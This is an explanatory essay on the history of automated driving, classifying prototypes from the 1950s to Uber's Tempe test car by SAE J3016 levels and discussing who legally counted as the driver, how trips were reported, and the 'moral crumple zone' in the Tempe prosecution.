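A sustained system keeps working between events and responds to them when they happen. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so it is Level 0. Ordinary cruise control is also Level 0 because it holds its speed regardless of traffic. Warnings are Level 0 too, since they leave all the driving to the person.

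The fallback is the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle. At Levels 1 and 2 the driver provides it and should already be watching. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must respond to a request to intervene, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4 the system provides the fallback itself by bringing the car to a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder.

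A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it to handle. A Level 3 or 4 system has to enforce this domain, so it should refuse to start outside it and detect when the car is about to leave it. A short gap in the lane markings need not count as leaving. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway system that uses a map or follows the car ahead to get past a few faded lines, and asks the person to take over only when the lines stay hidden for longer.

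Makers assign a system's level according to what they designed it to do. J3016 includes no test by which an outsider could determine the level, and poor performance does not change it. SAE International applies this rule to prototypes too, so a prototype's level depends on the intended production version. A system designed to be Level 4 does not become Level 2 because a test driver supervises it on the road, however hard that driver has to work.

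SAE has revised J3016 three times, in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) helped write the 2021 edition and publishes an equivalent text. According to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the main changes in that edition were a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support. Work on a successor had begun by 8 August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* from DIN, the German standards body. In September 2026, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) from BSI, the British standards body, still listed the 2021 text as current but under review.

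### Navlab 5, ARGO and the older cars

Navlab 5 was a Level 1 car for the 2,797 miles that RALPH steered. RALPH's continuous steering puts the car above Level 0, but it falls short of Level 2 because researchers worked the pedals. RALPH's search for the lane does not raise the level, because SAE counts finding the car's position between the lane markings as part of steering.

ARGO was also Level 1 in its automatic driving and platooning modes, because each automated only the steering.

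ARGO's supervised driving was Level 0 whichever of the team's documents is right, because warnings and brief emergency steering corrections are both Level 0. It would have been Level 1 only if the computer had kept steering after the danger had passed.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the documents describe very different machines. A system that only warns leaves the decision to the driver, while one that takes the wheel without asking is at level 7 or above and overrides a person who is already driving. In automatic driving, the driver had at least switched the computer on. SAE International deals with this by pointing to a separate framework, which sorts equipment into warnings, sustained automation and momentary intervention. J3016 assigns its levels only to sustained automation.

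The same questions can be used to classify the cars of the 1950s. General Motors' Unicontrol car and RCA's test car in Nebraska were both Level 0 because a person made all the driving decisions. Firebird III could steer along a cable and hold a preset speed at the same time, but it was Level 1 rather than Level 2 because its speed control did not respond to traffic.

### The case for and against Level 2 for VaMP

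VaMP's computers steered and controlled the speed at the same time, and the speed control responded to the vehicle ahead, so the car was at least Level 2. Whether it was higher depends on whether the driver or the system was responsible for monitoring the road and responding to events, and on which of them had to take over if the automation failed.

A person watched the road in VaMP the whole time, but under SAE's rule for test cars, a supervising safety driver does not lower the level of a system designed to drive without supervision. One could argue that VaMP was such a system, because in 1994 it found its own opportunities to overtake and needed only the driver's consent. On this view, the driver's consent was a precaution during testing, and VaMP was an early version of a Level 3 or Level 4 motorway car.

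A system that needs the driver's consent to overtake can still be Level 3, since SAE's examples include a Level 3 overtaking feature that starts only when the driver activates it. But that feature has to do all the watching that the manoeuvre requires. VaMP could not do this on the drive to Odense because it had no working view to the rear. Better performance from the same equipment would not have changed that, so the VaMP of 1995 was Level 2.

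The 1994 version is harder to classify, but it lacks two things that Level 3 requires. A Level 3 system must recognise the limits of its domain and ask for help in time. After the 1995 Odense drive, the Munich group still listed error detection as work for its next system, so the 1994 version is unlikely to have relied on it. A Level 3 system should also operate only in conditions it can handle, whereas VaMP in 1995 let its driver choose a speed too high for the range of its cameras. Level 4 would also require the car to stop safely after a failure without help. VaMP could stop behind another vehicle, but that does not show that it could stop safely when its own vision failed.

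Performance deficiencies do not change a system's level of automation, so these would be compatible with the higher classification if the group had designed VaMP to monitor itself and the monitoring had worked badly. That defense is weak if the group still planned to build the monitoring function.

Level 2 is therefore the better classification for both years, though with less certainty for 1994. The rule about test cars refers to the intended production version, and VaMP was a research car with no production version. Its designers never had to state what a customer would be allowed to stop doing. They hoped that cars would one day drive themselves, but that is little evidence of how they designed VaMP.

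### Test fleets and cars with empty seats

Google's software was at two levels depending on who sat behind the wheel. Under J3016, the person's role depends on the system's design and the instructions to the user. Google had told its employee volunteers to keep watching, so for them the car was Level 2. When professional test drivers supervised the same software, it was Level 4 if Google's engineers intended it for a car that needed no driver.

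Uber's car in Tempe is harder to classify. If Uber was developing software to drive without an operator, the rule about test cars makes it Level 4, even though an operator was supposed to watch the road. But the one-second delay before emergency braking relied partly on the operator, so the version on the road depended on a human in emergencies, as a Level 2 system does, and only the planned version could do without one.

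The cars in DARPA's races had nobody on board, and J3016 covers only roads open to the public, so its levels apply to them only by analogy. Level 4 is the closest, because their designers intended them to do all the driving within a domain of closed courses, and DARPA's staff could stop them but not drive them. The staff, who also watched the vehicles, had a role similar to that of the user in one of SAE's examples of Level 2, a parking system whose user stands outside the car, watches for obstacles and stops the car by releasing a button. But the parking system depends on its user to spot a dog in the way, while DARPA expected the race vehicles to avoid obstacles by themselves.

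At Princeton in 1960, the car was roughly Level 2 when an engineer sat in the driver's seat. The run with the seat empty looks like Level 4 in a tiny domain (RCA's test oval). It qualifies as Level 4 only if the car would also have stopped safely after a failure of the cable or its own electronics, which cannot be determined from a run in which everything worked.

| Car or mode | Work left to the human | Level |
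|---|---|---|
| RCA test car, Nebraska, 1957 | All the driving | 0 |
| General Motors Unicontrol car, 1958 | All the decisions, through a stick | 0 |
| General Motors Firebird III, 1958 | Keeping a distance, watching | 1 |
| Princeton car with an engineer, 1960 | Watching | 2, by analogy |
| Navlab 5, 1995 | Speed control, watching | 1 |
| VaMP, 1994 | Approving lane changes, watching | 2, less certain |
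| VaMP, 1995 | Choosing speed and lane, watching | 2 |
| ARGO, supervised driving, 1998 | All the driving, except in danger | 0 |
| ARGO, automatic driving, 1998 | Speed control, watching | 1 |
| DARPA race vehicles, 2004–07 | Stopping them by radio | 4, by analogy |
| Google's car with volunteers, 2012 | Watching | 2 |

### Levels and reliability

*Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* (2021), an article in SAE's magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, described the classification as "perpetually controversial". A common complaint is that a level does not measure how well a car drives. The prototypes support this complaint, since the vehicles in DARPA's 2004 race come out at Level 4 and Navlab 5 at Level 1, even though every race vehicle failed within a few miles and Navlab 5 crossed a continent.

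SAE International defends J3016 on the grounds that it only describes roles. It imposes no requirements and implies no judgement of performance, so a lower level does not imply that a system is unsafe. This is a good defence for most of the scale. Navlab 5 and ARGO have the same level because their drivers had the same job, and the figures for each trip show which car steered for longer without help.

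The defence is weaker at the boundary between Levels 3 and 4. Under J3016, a system that can bring itself to a safe stop in most foreseeable conditions, but not all, is still Level 3. Suppose two cars each stop safely after 99 failures in 100. One maker tells the person in the driver's seat to be ready to take over, so its car is Level 3. The other maker intended its car to cope with every failure and lets the person sleep, so its car is Level 4 with a defect. The two cars behave identically, but the Level 4 car is more dangerous because the person may be asleep when it fails to stop safely.

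A Level 4 label therefore implies that the system can reliably handle its own failures, since people need not respond to them. J3016 does not specify how reliable the system must be. SAE is entitled to leave regulators to set that requirement, but a buyer who sees the label may assume that someone has already done so.

### Levels as a ladder

Critics also complain that numbering the levels from 0 to 5 makes each one seem an improvement on the one below. SAE International rejects this reading, saying that the levels are names that do not indicate rank, merit, sophistication or order of deployment, and that a system cannot be at Level 2.5.

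The history of the prototypes supports SAE's position that its levels are neither a ranking nor a required sequence. The Princeton cars of 1960 controlled both steering and speed, but only on an oval track. Navlab 5 controlled only the steering 35 years later, yet it could cross a continent on ordinary highways. Google skipped Level 3 as a product when it gave up its supervised freeway car to work on one without a driver.

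SAE rejects the reading of its levels as an ordered progression, but its own wording encourages it. The names of the levels go from "partial" through "conditional" and "high" to "full", and its comparison with the German scheme describes categories that allow "a step-wise progression through the levels". The levels also have a real order, because at each level from 1 to 4 the machine takes on a job that it did not have at the level below.

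Difficulty depends as much on the domain as on the level, so a higher level is not always harder to achieve. SAE International notes that Level 4 vehicles have run for decades as airport shuttles and people movers, on enclosed courses where barriers keep everything else out. A Level 3 car for open roads and bad weather is harder to build. Under J3016, a system's level should therefore be stated together with its domain. VaMP was Level 2 on motorways with permanent white markings, and Navlab 5 was Level 1 on highways where RALPH could find a feature that ran along the road. Stating the domain prevents most of the misleading comparisons, but people seldom do so, probably because a single digit is easier to remember.

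### The human's work

The amount of work left to the human can also vary within a level. VaMP's safety driver did much more of each lane change in 1995 than in 1994, but the car's level was the same. Level 2 also includes both cars that fail often and cars that rarely fail, although by Bainbridge's argument the cars that rarely fail are harder to supervise.

SAE International defines the roles by what designers expect of people, regardless of what people do in practice. A driver who ignores the road at Level 1 is still the driver, and a person who falls asleep at Level 3 is still the fallback. This is reasonable for a classification, since a car's level should not change whenever its user stops paying attention. SAE also acknowledges that people may not perform their expected roles, and recommends monitoring the user, mainly at Levels 2 and 3, to guard against over-reliance and misuse. But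 anyone who designs a car around the expected role without asking whether people can perform it will repeat the mistake that Google's trial exposed.

J3016 classifies a test car by the level its makers designed it for. While a Level 4 system is on, the standard treats the person in the car as a passenger, with no duty to watch or respond. During testing, however, the safety driver has to watch constantly and prevent crashes. A reader who learns only that a test car is Level 4 will picture a passenger, when the car may depend on a supervisor for its safety. Reporting both the prototype's intended level and the work its safety driver did avoids this confusion.

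## Who counted as the driver

The word "driver" can mean the person who works the controls, the person legally responsible for how the car moves, or whoever gets the credit for the journey. In an ordinary car, one person is all three. When the Navlab 5 minivan crossed the United States, a computer steered while two researchers worked the pedals. The researchers would probably have been held responsible for a crash, but the minivan got most of the credit for the trip.

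### What the road treaties require

The 1968 Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must "at all times be able to control his vehicle or to guide his animals". The 1949 Geneva convention has almost the same wording. *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (Smith, 2020) counted 133 states that had joined one or both. The United States belongs only to the Geneva convention.

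The wording requires the driver to be able to control the car, but not to use the controls constantly. VaMP's safety driver could therefore satisfy it while the computers steered, accelerated and braked, as long as the driver could take over at any moment. The override equipment in these cars had a legal as well as a practical purpose.

Requiring drivers to be able to control the car is less strict than requiring them to pay attention. Google's volunteer who turned round at 65 miles an hour still had a working wheel and pedals within reach. A 2006 amendment to the Vienna convention addressed distraction, but its wording is stricter in some languages than in others. Smith notes that drivers "shall minimize" other activities in the English text, "must avoid" them in the French and "should avoid" them in the Russian.

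He describes three ways of applying the driver requirement to automated cars. Under the strictest, only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate counts as the driver. Under a looser reading, a human who can choose the destination or order the car to stop also counts. Under the third, the requirement does not apply, because the treaties were not written with automated driving in mind.

The safety drivers of the 1990s met even the strictest reading of "driver", so their trips did not depend on settling the question. Under the looser reading, DARPA's staff might have counted as the drivers of the race vehicles on a public road, even though they could only stop the vehicles by radio, not steer them.

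Governments later amended the Vienna convention to remove some of the doubt. Since 2016, a driver assistance system has conformed to the convention if the driver can override it or switch it off, as VaMP's and ARGO's drivers could, or if it meets certain other conditions. A further amendment, Article 34bis, treats the driver requirement as satisfied while a car uses an automated driving system that complies with a country's national law, but only within that country.

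Article 34bis leaves open who the driver is. A car can meet the driver requirement without any person or company becoming its driver. Smith thinks the ambiguity is deliberate, because some governments thought the treaty had to change and others thought it already allowed automated cars. The UK government took the second view and called the amendment "merely clarificatory".

### The first American testing laws

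Before 2011 no American state had a law written for automated cars, and test teams relied on having someone in the driver's seat. When the New York Times revealed Google's project in October 2010, the company's researchers said they had checked California's rules and concluded that their cars were legal because a human could override any error. The same reasoning would cover Navlab 5, whose researchers had their feet on the pedals and could take the wheel. The argument was reasonable, but it relied on traffic codes that assumed a human driver. Smith's 2014 article on the subject was cautiously titled *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States*.

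Nevada passed the first state law on autonomous vehicles in June 2011 and told its motor vehicle department to write the rules. The rules took effect in early 2012, shortly before Google's car took its driving test in Las Vegas. They required two people in a car being tested, with one seated where they could take control. If Arizona had adopted the same requirement, Uber could not have cut its crews to one person.

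The new laws also had to define the car's operator. Nevada chose the person who switches on the automatic system, even if that person is not in the car. California's 2012 law defined the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever switched the system on. Both definitions keep a human responsible, but that person may be unable to control the car. A technician who starts an empty car in a depot could still be its legal operator when it is miles away and the technician has no means of steering it.

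### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes a company responsible for the driving of cars that the government has authorised as able to drive themselves. This company, which the government designates as the car's "authorised self-driving entity", can face financial penalties. A person who sits where they could control the car, but is not controlling it while the automatic feature is on, is its "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives.

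The user-in-charge remains the driver for other legal purposes. The table shows how the Act would divide some typical cases.

| What happens | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The car breaks the speed limit with its automatic feature on | The authorised company |
| The person ignores a request to take over, and an offence follows after the time allowed | Generally the person |
| The person is drunk or has no licence | The person |
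| The car enters a toll road and nobody pays | The person |
| The person leaves the car parked illegally | The person |
| The person tampers with the car so that the feature works outside its approved area | The person |

The Act also covers mistakes that continue through a handover. If the car cuts in front of a cyclist and the person takes the wheel half a second before the collision, they commit no driving offence by failing to prevent it, provided they did what a careful and competent driver could have done in that time. This is a better rule than a fixed number of seconds because takeover times vary so much.

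Anyone who relies on the immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. A record of when the feature was on would be important evidence. ARGO's computer kept such a log in 1998, but its makers used it to calculate percentages.

The immunity does not yet protect anyone in practice. The government still has to settle its safety principles, which define how safe a self-driving car must be. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), the consultation on the principles ran until 9 September 2026, and the draft sets the standard of a careful and competent human driver. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* adds that Parliament must approve the final version, and that a consultation on the wider rules should follow around the turn of the year. The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger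 services has been in force since 15 May 2026.

Under the Act, a test car that the government has not authorised has no user-in-charge. A safety driver in Britain is therefore still legally an ordinary driver, although a customer who later buys the finished car may not be. For the same reason, the Act would not have changed the legal position of the people in the prototypes, and the researchers in Navlab 5 and the driver of ARGO were also controlling the speed.

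Smith suggests that companies will be the real drivers of automated cars, since they supervise the cars, update the software and maintain the data. This describes commercial fleets well but the prototypes less well, because the people who had written the software were often in the car, and university teams had no customers to look after once a trip ended.

### How the trips were reported

On its page about the 1995 trip, Carnegie Mellon University put the word "drove" in quotation marks and added in brackets that the two researchers handled the throttle and brake. *The Surprisingly Long History of Driverless Cars* (Roos, 2026) describes more than 98 per cent of the same trip as "fully autonomous". That percentage is right for steering, but the description leaves out the researchers' control of the pedals.

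In its 2015 retelling, Carnegie Mellon University wrote that the Navlab 5 minivan "steered itself", which is accurate, but also that the researchers drove "autonomously" across the Hoover Dam. It called the Delphi car's 2015 crossing "the same feat", although that car was supposed to handle speed and lane changes too. A journalist could easily conclude from this account that Navlab 5 had done all the driving.

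Pomerleau and Jochem called the trip "No Hands Across America", which Jalopnik describes as a play on "Hands Across America", a 1986 charity event in which millions of people tried to form a human chain across the country. The name was nearly accurate, since the researchers' hands were off the wheel for all but about 52 miles. But they still worked the pedals and watched the road.

Photographs can also fail to show whether the driver or the car controlled the speed. At a press day on the Escondido Freeway in 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997), reporters posed with a newspaper at the wheel and waved their arms out of the window for television. The cars at that event could control their own speed, so the images gave a fair impression. A photograph of Navlab 5's driver with both hands in the air would have looked just as convincing, even with the driver's foot on the accelerator.

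Roos' other examples show the same pattern. The table compares them with the evidence from the teams.

| Trip or test | Roos' account | What the human did |
|---|---|---|
| RCA, Nebraska, 1957 | The car "steered and accelerated without a hitch" | Steered by a meter and worked the pedals |
| VaMP and its sister car near Paris, 1994 | No human intervention | Approved each lane change |
| VaMP to Odense, 1995 | "Drove autonomously" to Denmark | Set the speed and started each lane change |
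| Navlab 5, 1995 | Over 98 per cent "fully autonomous" | Worked the pedals throughout |

The claim about Paris might even be literally true, since approving a lane change does not count as an intervention.

Project teams, like popular writers, could make the human less visible. The University of Parma's short public *Tour Description* describes the 1998 tour as an attempt to show that cheap cameras and computers could "automatically drive a vehicle" in different conditions. It does not mention that ARGO's driver controlled the speed, although the team's technical papers make this clear.

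### Autonomy as a story about machines

David Mindell, a historian of technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that full autonomy is a myth. His evidence came from undersea vehicles, aircraft, drones and spacecraft, which all have a longer history of automation than cars. On the Apollo missions, a computer helped to fly the lunar module, but on every landing the commander took partial control near the surface. Mindell concluded that automation usually moves human work to another place or time, and that people are wrong to expect machines to progress steadily towards operating without people.

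The prototypes support the claim that automation moves human work to another time or place. ALVINN could steer a road only because a person had driven it first. DARPA took people out of the race vehicles but had others follow in 30 pickup trucks.

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, made a related argument in a 2017 article about a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla was steering and controlling its speed on Autopilot. He wrote that "self-driving" and "autonomous" cars are misnamed, because their builders' assumptions shape how the cars behave. According to Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, Stilgoe also found that both Tesla and the crash investigators pushed responsibility onto the driver, no matter who or what was in control.

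A vehicle's autonomy is more usefully judged by what people did during the drive than by the engineering that came before it. If engineers' past work counted against a machine's autonomy, no machine would be autonomous, and the word could not distinguish Navlab 5 from a lift. The researchers' work on the pedals matters because Navlab 5 would have had no speed control without it. Their work on RALPH in the months before the trip does not make the program's steering less automatic.

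The teams published enough detail about the human work for a reader to correct the popular versions of these trips, and the history does not show that anyone set out to hide it. Later accounts usually leave out a qualification, such as Carnegie Mellon's sentence in brackets, which a writer can drop without noticing that this changes the meaning.

From 7 January 2027, sellers in Britain may use terms such as "autonomous", "driverless" and "self-driving" only for vehicles with official approval. The penalties are fines and up to two years in prison, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026). The rules apply to marketing, so historians could still call Navlab 5 autonomous.

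### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, and so protects the technology's reputation.

1. Control in an automated system is spread among many people, including designers, managers, regulators and the operator.
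2. The operator often has little real control in an emergency, because the system gives poor information or because a person who has only been monitoring has to take over suddenly.
3. Responsibility does not spread in the same way. American aviation rules still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls.
4. After an accident, the press and officials look first at the nearest human.

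If all four hold, the operator will often take more of the blame than their share of control justifies. Elish argues that the system's design and the public reaction to its failure direct blame to the operator, even if nobody plans it. She does not claim that the operator is always innocent or has the least control.

She supports this with two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level and readings from an auxiliary tank misled them. Early headlines attributed the accident to human error. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. All 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the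 icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish also gives a case in which the operators were not blamed. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have seen the fault. She infers that operators are most at risk of blame after sudden, highly publicised accidents. Two cases that fit the pattern and one that does not are enough to illustrate it but not to measure how common it is, and Elish chose all three.

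One of her examples from cars closely resembles VaMP. In 2015 Tesla proposed that its cars would change lanes only after the driver approved by using the indicator. In VaMP, the driver's approval was a safety check by a person who could see the traffic. In a car on sale, it can also make the driver responsible for the computer's proposed decision.

### The prosecution of the Tempe operator

Elish published her article before prosecutors charged the operator of Uber's car, and predicted that self-driving cars would "probably" create moral crumple zones. She was writing about public perceptions and left legal liability aside, but she thought such perceptions could influence the law. The criminal case that followed is therefore a useful test of her prediction.

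Within days of the crash in 2018, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. In 2019 prosecutors announced that they found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

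On 28 July 2023 the backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. The court left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reported that she had told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere".

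The case fits Elish's argument on several points. Uber's engineers had programmed the one-second delay and disabled the Volvo's emergency braking, and its managers had removed the second operator. The remaining operator had no say in any of this, but she was the only person the state prosecuted. Public attention turned to her before investigators published even their preliminary findings.

The comparison is weak on control. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments, and the pilots of Flight 447 had conflicting warnings and little time, but the Tempe operator had a clear windscreen, a working brake and a simple instruction to watch the road. An article in the Arizona State Law Journal asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly, but Uber had not asked for that. On the NTSB's figures, somebody watching the road would have had almost two seconds to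 start braking.

The journal also calls the car Level 3, but Uber had told its operators to watch the road all the time. At Level 3, the operator could have waited for the car to alert her to take over, which would have been a strong defence.

The most direct reply to Elish is that a trained, paid supervisor accepts a real duty. A lifeguard's job is also mostly uneventful, but few people would excuse one who watched television during a drowning. The operator had trained for the job and knew the route, but chose to watch a programme instead of the road.

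This reply justifies blaming the operator, but not blaming only her. One way to divide the fault is to ask, for each party in turn, whether the crash would still have happened if that party had been careful. An attentive operator would probably have prevented it, and the Volvo's own braking system probably would have too if Uber had left it on. Both the operator and the company failed, and neither failure excuses the other. An employer that relies on a person's attention also has to check that the person is paying attention, which Uber seldom did.

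The NTSB criticised Uber and Arizona as well as the operator. Uber quickly reached a settlement with Herzberg's family and took more than 90 test cars off Arizona's roads. The blame was therefore more widely shared than Elish's model predicts, but only the operator was punished criminally. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide how far the company's choices reduced her responsibility.
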